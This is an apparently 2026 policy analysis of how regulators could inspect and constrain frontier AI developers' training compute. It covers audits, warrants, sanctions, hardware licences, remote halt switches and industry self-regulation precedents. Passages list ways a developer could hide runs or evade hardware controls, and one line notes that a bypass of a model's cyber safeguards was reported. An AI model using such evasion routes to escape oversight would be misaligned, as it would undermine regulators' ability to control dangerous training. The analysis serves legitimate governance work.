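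The audit also measures a developer against its own promises. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities regulation because it requires disclosure without letting Illinois decide which models are good or bad. Holding a company to its own rules reduces arguments over the standard, since it can hardly object to rules it wrote. The industry group TechNet still complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A count of chips or FLOP would be less open to that complaint than an opinion on whether a company had managed catastrophic risk properly. But a developer whose framework contains no limit on compute cannot fail the audit by training a larger model than its rivals expected.

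The states' power to regulate frontier AI is in dispute. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A federal statute could settle the question. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. Licensing would give the government some control over who may audit, whereas the Illinois law largely lets developers choose, within its independence rules.

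### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control: model monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The monitoring covers dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and is meant to stop models from breaking into other systems. The Accord sets no limit on training compute.

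The Accord is one page long, and the president called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different depth, and a rival would learn little from either result. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) saw a giant loophole in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her own firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may conduct them.

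The Accord's main advantage is that its signatories consented to it. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and Yeni Şafak reports that the text allows for its measures to become law later. If the companies agreed on how to measure training compute, Congress could write that method into a statute with less risk of a fight over definitions. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

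### A powerful order under a disputed standard

The US government can act quickly against a developer when it already has the legal power, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) explains that the order relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

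Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed that officials had reacted to a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company called the order disproportionate and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. An unnamed senior official, speaking to Fox Business, instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response to the government's concerns (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

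Technical staff from both sides met on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models (Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026)). Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). But there was no published standard that Anthropic could have used to learn what a model needed to do to win approval, or that its rivals could use to predict whether their next models would pass.

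The government therefore had legal power and could impose a heavy burden, but it had no agreed standard and discussed the evidence with Anthropic only after issuing the order. Distrust already existed because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk. A developer could reasonably worry that officials had singled it out, even if the security concern was genuine.

Anthropic still obeyed within hours, so disputed authority does not always prevent compliance. It helped that anyone with an account could see whether the models were still available, and that Anthropic could not have kept serving hundreds of millions of users in secret. A training run is much easier to hide. A regulator that tried to control training through similar letters might get prompt obedience on whatever it could observe, but also encourage developers to move disputed work out of its view.

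### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace-safety inspector asked to enter the non-public area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. Congress had authorised such inspections without one, but the Supreme Court ruled five to three that this part of the law was unconstitutional.

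The decision still allows random inspections with a warrant. The Court did not require evidence that a particular business had broken the law. A judge can issue a warrant if the agency chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The agency can apply without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. A compute regulator could therefore select clusters at random and obtain a warrant for each one.

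Inspectors need no warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspecting a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without warrants must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. To meet the last condition, the law must tell owners that inspections will happen and limit when, where and how inspectors search.

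*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries look narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because owners had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

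Frontier AI might qualify as a fifth industry that can be inspected without a warrant. The argument in favour comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Court upheld warrantless mine inspections. It reasoned that a long history of regulation could not be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power would then never qualify. But nuclear plants operate under detailed federal licences, whereas American law so far mainly requires frontier developers to publish and report information. Writing a statute that depends on warrantless entry would therefore be a considerable risk. If a court struck the power down after two years, a developer that had refused entry would be vindicated, and those that had cooperated would have exposed their secrets for nothing.

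The satellite searches described earlier probably do not require a warrant. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court ruled that environmental regulators did not need one to photograph a chemical plant from the air, even though its owner had refused an inspection. The law on power meters is less clear. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city in Illinois was conducting a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested needed two readings a second, or 1,800 in the time the city took one, and it would be used to catch violations. Businesses have weaker privacy rights than households, but a regulator should not assume that a warrant for one visit also allows it to leave a meter in place afterward.

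### What an inspection statute would need

For the four developers, a statute that relied on warrants could contain these provisions:

1. Congress names the regulator and lists what inspectors may examine, such as chips, serial numbers, cables, power readings and job logs. It excludes the contents of model weights.
2. The regulator publishes a neutral plan for choosing sites, for example a random draw in which larger clusters have a higher chance of selection. It keeps the dates secret.
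3. Inspectors may apply for a warrant without notice to the operator, and a judge is available at any hour, since data centres never close.
4. A developer that objects to a demand for records gets a prompt hearing before it has to hand them over, but must preserve them in the meantime.
5. For an unregistered site, which the random draw would miss, inspectors show the judge specific evidence, such as unexplained power use.
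6. A separate authorisation covers permanent meters and network taps. It fixes what they record, how long the regulator keeps the readings and what else it may use them for.
7. Refusing a valid warrant is an offence in itself, so the regulator need not also prove an illegal training run.

The fourth provision matters most for speed. The Court suggested in *Patel* that an officer who feared tampering could guard a hotel's register until the hearing. At a data centre, the operator could give a court sealed copies of its logs, or the regulator could hold hashes of them. The statute should also set a deadline for the hearing and say whether inspectors may proceed during an appeal, since a developer could complete six consecutive 29-day training runs during a six-month appeal.

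Requiring warrants need not overwhelm the courts. In *Barlow's*, the Court expected most businesses to consent to inspection without one. If the owners of a quarter of the large sites always refused, a regulator making the 2,800 visits a year in the earlier example would need about 700 warrants, or 13 a week. Most of the work would be preparing a standard application that judges came to accept.

A law like this would give a regulator legal power and much of a fair procedure. Congress would still have to choose a standard, such as requiring developers to declare runs above 10^26 FLOP, and set a penalty large enough to matter. It is harder to predict whether developers would regard the system as fair, and whether that would change their behavior.

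### Does fairness make companies comply?

The best-known evidence comes from *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), in which the psychologist Tom Tyler reported a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents. His team interviewed about half of them again a year later. He asked whether they obeyed everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported obeying more often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought punishment was and whether they considered the offence wrong. How legitimate they considered the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

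According to Tyler, people want fair treatment from an authority, which means a chance to give their side, a neutral decision-maker, respect, and some reason to believe that the authority means well. Lutnick's letter did badly on the first two because it came before the technical meetings and named no standard that a neutral person could apply. A compute regulator could do better with little extra effort by explaining its decisions, inspecting all four developers under the same plan, and hearing a developer before accusing it.

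It is less clear how far fairness causes compliance. The Chicago residents described their own behaviour, and people who already obey the law may take a kinder view of the police. In a Queensland trial, police who followed a script for polite and even-handed breath tests improved drivers' opinions of them, but a similar trial in Scotland slightly worsened drivers' opinions. Both trials mainly measured attitudes rather than compliance. Nagin and Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that it had not established that fair treatment by officials makes people obey the law.

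Applying these findings to AI developers requires a further inference, because Tyler's residents were deciding whether to drop litter or drive too fast, and most had little to gain from doing so. A developer answers to investors, has lawyers to assess its risks, and may believe that the first company to build a powerful system will dominate the market. Its chief executive might respect the regulator and still decide that the company cannot risk falling behind.

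The deterrence formula can show how much this matters. Let v be the value a developer places on obeying a rule it accepts, which it gives up by cheating whether or not anyone finds out. The detection probability needed to deter it is then:

q ≥ (G − v) ÷ (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and the light penalty of 0.25, a v of 0.2 reduces the required probability from 0.8 to 0.64, which makes an inspectorate's job much easier. But if the race raises the gain to 10, with v and the penalty unchanged, the required probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. Fairness helps most when the temptation is moderate, and the temptation of an unassailable lead could outweigh it.

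Research on regulated businesses gives Tyler some support. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied Australian nursing homes and found that compliance tended to improve after inspectors had treated managers as trustworthy. As organisations with money at stake, nursing homes resemble AI developers more closely than individual drivers do. But they are not racing one another, and an inspector can see a neglected patient more easily than a hidden training run. A regulator that simply trusted all four developers would also give none of them any assurance about the other three.

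Perceived fairness may matter more to a developer's employees than to its board. A company cannot run a secret cluster without engineers. They are individuals, like the people Tyler studied, and they have less to gain from a violation than shareholders do. In the earlier example of 50 people who knew of a hidden site, the chance of at least one report over a year was about 45%. If respect for the regulator doubled each person's chance of reporting, that figure would rise to 70%. If each person's chance halved because they thought the regulator was biased or had treated their company unjustly, it would fall to 26%.

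## Enforcing the rules when the regulator's authority is disputed

Suppose an inspector with a warrant arrives at a site where one of the four developers has 100,000 H100s, and the developer refuses to let her in. Its lawyers call the inspection law invalid and promise to appeal. The developer may be hiding an undeclared training run, or it may only be protecting its methods. If a run began that morning, it will pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

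A judge who upholds the warrant can fine the developer for contempt and send marshals to open the door. But if a higher court suspends the warrant during the appeal, the regulator has to rely on penalties that somebody else can impose in the meantime.

The regulator always knows when a developer refuses an inspection, but knowing this does not stop a hidden run. Under the earlier deterrence condition, the penalty for refusing must therefore be at least as large as the developer's gain from the run. If the penalty is smaller, a cheating developer can turn away every inspector and accept the penalty.

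| Source of cost | Who decides | How soon it hurts | Would rivals believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld chips | Chipmakers or the government | Months | Yes, but too slow for one run |
| Withheld cloud capacity | Cloud companies | Hours | Only if the law obliges them to act |
| Withheld electricity | Utilities | Hours, if the site has no generators | Rarely |
| Forfeited deposit | An escrow agent | Days | Yes, because the agent already holds the money |
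| Lost insurance | Insurers | Up to a year | Only if the developer must have cover |
| Lost government contracts | Public buyers | Weeks | If the contracts are large |
| Liability to investors | Courts and securities regulators | Years | If the developer made a specific claim |
| Suspended obligations | The other developers | Days or weeks | Yes, because they control it |
| Publicity and whistleblowers | Journalists and staff | Days | Hard to predict |

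Congress could also raise the fines. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports on a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Fines could reach $20 million a day, so a 29-day refusal could cost $580 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation. A developer that expected to win its appeal would still give the fine much less weight.

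### Chips, cloud services and electricity

Withholding new chips does not affect the 100,000 already on the site. It hurts the developer because rivals keep adding computing power. If theirs grew as fast as the world's stock, at the 2.6-fold annual rate given earlier, they would have 8% more after 29 days and 61% more after six months. A developer that expected an undeclared run to win the race could easily accept that disadvantage.

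American controls on China are the main evidence of what happens when computing power is withheld. Late in 2026, Washington said that data centres would need a licence to rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the venture capitalist Bob Chen called the combined restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term. Others expected them to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. An American developer has fewer substitutes, but Google designs its own chips and would have little to fear if Nvidia stopped supplying it. A chipmaker that had invested in one developer might also use a rule on withholding supply to hurt another.

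A cloud company can act much faster. Ansari rates denial of cloud access as ready to use now, because providers already suspend accounts for other reasons. If the developer rents the site, the provider may be able to let the inspector in. The provider could also cut off the training cluster but keep the servers that answer customers' queries running, which would make the sanction easier to justify.

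Rivals would be right to doubt that a provider would do this voluntarily. It would lose income from one of its largest customers, which might also sue it for breach of contract. Providers that agreed to cut off a customer together could also violate competition law. A statute could solve these problems by requiring the provider to act within 24 hours of an order and protecting it from claims. None of this helps if the developer owns its cluster or if the provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer.

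Cutting off the electricity would stop the chips at once, unless the site had its own turbines. But it would also stop every other customer's work in the building. Utilities normally disconnect customers for unpaid bills or safety problems, not because a regulator suspects a violation. Rivals would expect a shutoff only after a court order.

### Deposits, insurance and investors

The four developers could agree in advance to each place a deposit with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds the money under a contract. A developer would lose part of its deposit for every day it kept inspectors out. If it disputed the regulator's authority, it would have to sue to get that money back, whereas it could keep its money while appealing a fine.

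In the earlier calculation, a penalty worth four times the gain counted for 0.25 times the gain because the developer gave it a one-in-sixteen chance of surviving a legal challenge. If the developer instead thought the escrow agent had an 80% chance of keeping a forfeited deposit of the same size, the deposit would count for 3.2 times the gain. The regulator would then need a 24% chance of detecting a hidden run, down from 80%. For a run worth $100 million, the deposit would be $400 million, and tying it up at 5% interest would cost the developer $20 million a year.

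American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the likely harm, so the contract would need a careful estimate of the harm a developer's refusal would do to the others. Forfeited money should also go to a neutral fund, since rivals that received it would gain from provoking refusals. The contract's greatest weakness is that a developer can decline to sign it. Congress could require the deposit from anyone operating a registered cluster, but a hostile developer would then challenge that law too.

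Insurers can make inspections a condition of cover. They have a financial reason to investigate, and the developer has agreed to their terms. But a policy often runs for a year, and a rich company can do without one unless the law, its lenders or its landlords require it. An insurer that covered all four developers would also learn a lot about each of them.

The government could refuse to buy from a developer that kept inspectors out. That would hurt a company with large defence contracts but barely affect one that sells mainly to consumers. Officials could also easily misuse this power to punish a company for its politics and cite the refused inspection as the reason. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has already made developers wary of procurement decisions.

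Liability to investors depends on what the developer has told them. A company that issues a false prospectus can be liable to buyers of its shares even if the mistake was innocent. A developer that had promised investors full compliance with AI rules would therefore take a serious risk by hiding a training run. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report carried by The Times of Israel, described Anthropic and OpenAI as heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI had put off going public that year. The lawsuits would take years, and a developer could avoid most of the risk by telling investors only that it disputed the inspection.

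### When rivals suspend their own obligations

A developer that refuses inspectors while its rivals admit them learns that they are complying and tells them nothing in return. If their agreement gives them the right, the other three developers can respond by ending their own cooperation without a court's permission. This is the only penalty that doesn't depend on the regulator's authority.

Under the basic rule, rivals could respond by withholding their compliance reports from the refusing developer while still sending them to the regulator. The refuser would lose its assurance that rivals were complying, but the public would still be protected. If the rule also capped training runs, rivals might suspend the cap as well. If they heard of the refusal after one day, needed three weeks to prepare and had clusters the same size as the refuser's, they would finish their runs about 22 days after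 the refuser. The violation would still give the refuser a lead, but of about three weeks instead of several months.

This response becomes less effective as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies a pause between the United States and China, notes that a secret advance takes less time as compute accumulates, even if the two sides remain equally capable. With 2.6 times as many chips, the refusing developer could finish its 29-day run in about 11 days, so an alert and response that were fast enough in the first year might be too slow in the second.

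Letting developers suspend their obligations when a rival refuses inspection can also destroy the cap it is meant to protect. A developer that wanted to escape the cap might provoke a refusal, or treat a dispute over an inspector's badge as a breach. The agreement could reduce that danger by allowing suspension only after a neutral panel had confirmed the refusal, and by restoring the obligations once inspectors got in.

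*Coordinated Pausing* uses reciprocity in the opposite direction. When one developer discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities, all frontier developers pause certain work until they have analysed the danger and taken precautions. This requires each developer to believe that the others have stopped. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic rolled back training of one model in February 2026 and froze some of its training environments in April, but disclosed neither delay until August. Its rivals could not have matched these delays without knowing about them. Similarly, if a developer refuses entry to inspectors and later claims to have halted its run, the others would need sealed chips or an inspector's report before resuming their own obligations.

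### Publicity and the people inside

The regulator can announce within minutes, and at almost no cost, that a developer has turned inspectors away. The news could worry customers, investors and recruits. But the developer would say it was defending its users' privacy against an unlawful search, and people who already distrusted the regulator might well believe it. Publicity also harms an honest developer as much as a dishonest one.

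Employees may know what the chips are doing, so they could expose a hidden run that publicity alone would not reveal. The Times of Israel reported that public calls for a slowdown by Amodei, Altman and Musk in September 2026 followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who left with a dire warning. This suggests that companies cannot easily ignore insiders, though one resignation doesn't prove that insiders will expose a hidden run. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they might notice a run that inspectors at the gate could not. Their contracts would have to let them report it, and the developer could still cancel their badges.

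The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for staff who report legal violations or dangers to public safety. If 20 employees knew of the run and each one's chance of reporting it in the first week rose from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one report would rise from 18% to 64%. The regulator would still have to check any report, as with hidden clusters, but the report could give a judge grounds to act quickly.

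### Hardware that can stop a run

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that the threat of legal action may make domestic enforcement feasible today, without new technology. That is plausible if courts rule quickly and the developer obeys. Hardware controls are meant for the remaining cases, in which a court would rule only after the training run.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls the separate processor that issues receipts for a chip's work a guarantee processor, and puts it in the same tamper-proof enclosure as the chip. The guarantee processor encrypts and signs the data leaving the enclosure. Besides blocking forbidden work, it could stop the AI chip if nobody had installed a firmware update for, say, three months. Ansari describes versions that erase their secret keys and permanently disable the chip if someone breaks into the enclosure.

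Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip itself. Each controls circuitry the chip needs and stops working when its licence runs out. A milder version would let an unlicensed chip keep running at 1% of its normal speed. The refusing developer's 29-day run would then take about eight years.

Licences would have to be short, because a 90-day licence would leave time for three 29-day training runs. With a seven-day licence, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do at most 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the licence expired and they stopped. The regulator could shut them down by withholding the next licence, without entering the building or persuading a supplier to act.

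These controls work only on chips that have them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a cheat could stockpile older chips, sabotage the enclosures during manufacture, or move chips to a secret data centre and tamper with them there. A registry and inspections would therefore still be necessary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests certifying guarantee processors much like existing security modules. Certification could give developers some assurance about the design, but it would not show whether a particular batch had left the factory intact.

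For existing clusters, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with links limited to internet speeds, such as 100 megabytes a second. Answering queries needs much less communication than training does, so customers could keep using finished models.

The slower links might not be slow enough. If the developer in the earlier example, whose model's updates occupy two terabytes, used a training method that exchanges updates only once every 500 ten-second steps, each exchange would take 20,000 seconds after 5,000 seconds of calculation. The run would take five times as long, or about 145 days. At the stricter limit of 100 kilobytes a second that the same article suggests, a single exchange would take 231 days. Better compression would shorten both times. Somebody also has to change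 the cables, and because the refusing developer is keeping everyone out, a cloud company or a court officer would have to do it.

### Chips that can only run finished models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause in frontier training, lasting perhaps ten years. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Training calculates how each of a model's weights should change, while inference only applies the existing weights. Co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict the operations needed for training. They might also run only approved models.

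The proposal relies on the small number of suppliers. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three people who helped write the proposal, notes that only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, which depend on mirrors from a single German firm. Some chips already have one model's design and weights built into them. Few customers want them now because new models soon replace old ones, but a pause would make them a better investment.

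A developer with nothing but inference-only chips could lock out inspectors for a month without alarming its rivals much. But the 100,000 H100s in the example can all train models, and the authors accept that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete count of such chips. Inspectors would still have to verify what the old chips were doing until those chips were gone.

It is also uncertain how well restricting chips to inference would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warns that users could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort. A developer could also carry out reinforcement learning by generating the model's attempts at tasks on inference-only chips and updating the weights on a much smaller hidden cluster. Chips with fixed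 weights would prevent this, as would chips that could run only approved models, provided the approval system was secure.

A complete switch to inference-only chips would be far too restrictive for the four developers, whose rule allows declared training. Owners of such chips could instead face fewer inspections. This would help protect the secrets of developers that mainly serve customers and give inspectors more time for clusters that can train.

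### Who would hold the controls

A remote switch could stop the refusing developer within days, or an innocent one just as quickly. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because it would give whoever held the authority great power over everyone else. One answer is a cryptographic system that allows a halt only when several parties, each with a separate key, approve it.

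Suppose each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of supporting an unjustified halt and a 10% chance of failing to support a justified one in time. The number of keys required changes both risks:

| Approvals needed to halt a cluster | Chance of an unjustified halt | Chance that a justified halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
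| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A three-of-five rule does well on both counts, but only if the keyholders are independent. If a president appointed all five, they could give way to the same pressure. A better group might include the regulator, a judge, a technical body chosen by Congress, an insurer and someone the developers chose together. The developers should not hold a majority of the keys, because three of them could then stop the fourth just before a product launch.

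Chips with expiring licences stop running if the keyholders do nothing, whereas chips that rely on a halt command keep running. If the keyholders disagree or someone attacks their computers, expiring licences could therefore stop every cluster in the country, including those that serve hospitals. A sensible compromise would be to renew licences automatically unless three keyholders object, and to let an expired licence block large training runs but not inference.

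Even a distrustful developer might accept such a switch if it applied equally to its rivals, since the switch would protect it from their refusals too. It would want a published design, compensation for a wrongful halt, and proof that the keyholders could not read its data and that nobody could steal the keys. Nobody can offer all of this yet. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control over training, rated it speculative, and noted that the governance of the keys was still an open question.

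### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade the plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO revealed the grades to the operators' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the heads of weak plants had to face their peers.

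The operators had good reason to care about one another's plants, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute after a major accident at any American plant, and the maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only INPO members and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

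At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer reviewers from INPO identified many of the problems, but it took a regulator with the power to close the plant to make the owner act. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's chief executive retired within months.

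American reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because federal rules also became stricter and operators gained experience.

The four developers could copy INPO's mixed inspection teams, but an engineer from a rival developer could learn how to take the inspected company's customers. Most nuclear operators didn't face this risk in the 1980s because they were local monopolies with regulated prices. The developers' interests are also less aligned than the nuclear operators' were. A disaster caused by one developer might lead to restrictions on all four, but an undeclared training run that succeeded would benefit one at the others' expense.

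### What the chemical industry's programme achieved

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also began amid distrust, especially from the public after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. Responsible Care's members promised to follow such codes, but in the 1990s the programme had no outside certification or penalties for poor performance.

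King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report. Their sample covered about 1,500 companies, and they adjusted for differences in plant size and products, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

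King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Companies chose whether to join, so the study cannot show how members would have behaved outside the programme, but it is strong evidence that joining was a poor sign of good conduct. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three problems that fit these results. Bad performers may join to improve their image, members may make less effort once they share the programme's good reputation, and companies outside it may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

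All three could affect AI developers. A developer planning an undeclared run would have good reason to sign a voluntary accord, and if the accord had no penalty for turning inspectors away, rivals could infer almost nothing from the signature. Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, according to Chemical Processing, so a weak scheme can be strengthened. King and Lenox's data predate those changes and do not show whether the changes worked.

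Insurers, a regulator and shared liability backed the nuclear scheme, while early Responsible Care relied on reputation. Peach Bottom's owner would have risked its insurance and licence by refusing, whereas a chemical company that ignored its code had much less to lose. The two industries differ in many other ways, and two cases cannot establish that sanctions made the difference.

### Graduated sanctions among four companies

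A developer that refuses to comply may be honest, so starting with a shutdown would be unfair and would confirm the fears of developers that already distrust the regulator. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend starting with persuasion and moving to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company keeps resisting. They draw this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Persuasion works better when the company knows that the regulator can and will revoke its licence if necessary. They would also give public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and a role in enforcement, to make it harder for the industry to capture the regulator.

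Escalating sanctions depend on two conditions that may not hold here. The regulator needs time to escalate, but a developer could complete five training runs during five month-long steps. The regulator also needs a final sanction that companies believe it will use. Closing a developer with hundreds of millions of users would do so much damage that the developer might not believe the threat. A threat to shut down only its training cluster would be more credible.

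In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom reached a similar conclusion about penalties by studying communities that had shared pastures and irrigation water for generations. The successful communities had clear membership, let users help write the rules, settled disputes cheaply, and began with small penalties. The users did much of the monitoring themselves. In some Spanish irrigation systems, each farmer watched the one whose turn came before his to make sure he didn't keep the water too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who caught someone grazing too many cows could keep half of the fine.

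The four developers meet some of these conditions. They are few, everyone knows who they are, and they could help write the rules. But a developer cannot see a rival's training run the way a farmer can see water in a ditch, so mutual monitoring needs instruments or inspectors. Small penalties worked for Ostrom's farmers partly because they expected to share the same water for decades, as did their children. A developer that hopes to gain a lead this year that its rivals cannot close has much less reason to protect its standing.

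Graduated sanctions can still work if the steps are quick and the developer can stop them at any time by letting the inspector in. For the refusal in the example, they might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspector offers managed access and orders the developer to preserve its logs |
| 1 | A judge hears both sides, and the regulator tells the other three developers of the refusal |
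| 3 | The developer starts to lose its deposit, a little more each day |
| 7 | The cloud company or the keyholders stop large training runs on the cluster |
| 14 | Rivals may suspend their obligations, and the regulator asks the court to close the site |

An honest developer would have a week to agree on safeguards before losing any computing power. A run that began on day 0 and stopped on day 7 would have completed about a quarter of the operations needed to reach the threshold. But if the run was already three weeks old when the inspector arrived, the same steps would not stop it until it had roughly reached the threshold. The regulator should therefore be able to ask the judge for an immediate halt after an alarm from a power meter.

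### A power that officials could misuse

Officials who can find every large cluster, enter it and stop its work could use that power for other purposes. They might inspect a critic's company every week, help a favoured developer by halting its rival, or use network taps to read customers' conversations. Critics of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that includes a mutual power to halt chips, have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia".

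Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip regulation would resemble existing US rules for drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers of these drugs register and accept inspections, pharmacies must prove that they are secure, and sales are recorded in a database that doctors can consult. He writes that these rules cause paperwork and shortages but have not produced a police state. He thinks AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not cover ordinary phones or laptops. He adds that the Trump administration introduced its own chip rules in January 2026, with identity checks on customers and independent tests of the chips, and few people objected.

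It would be hard to argue that listing a few hundred industrial sites intrudes on private life more than recording patients' prescriptions does, so the comparison is a good answer to the claim that registration and inspection are inherently tyrannical. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. This figure is very rough, since a chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile.

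Alexander's comparison with drug inspection is less convincing for remote switches and data taps. A drug inspector cannot remotely shut down every pharmacy in the country, and inspecting pills doesn't expose their owner's conversations. Alexander points out that AI companies already monitor chats and sometimes debate whether to call the police. That weakens the claim that a tap would end users' privacy, but it doesn't justify giving the government another means of access. He also concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

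The Institute for Progress offers five criteria for AI policy that can help here. A measure should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and have few drawbacks if the risks prove small. It also should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

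A registry of large clusters meets these criteria fairly well because it costs little and affects few companies. Power meters also do well if they record only electricity use. A switch limited to large undeclared training runs would not affect existing services, but replacing millions of chips to install it would waste a lot of money if the danger never appeared. A switch that one official could use on any chip would fail the fifth criterion outright. The fourth criterion supports quick action against the refusing developer, since a slow response would leave the three developers that admitted inspectors worse off than the one that didn't.

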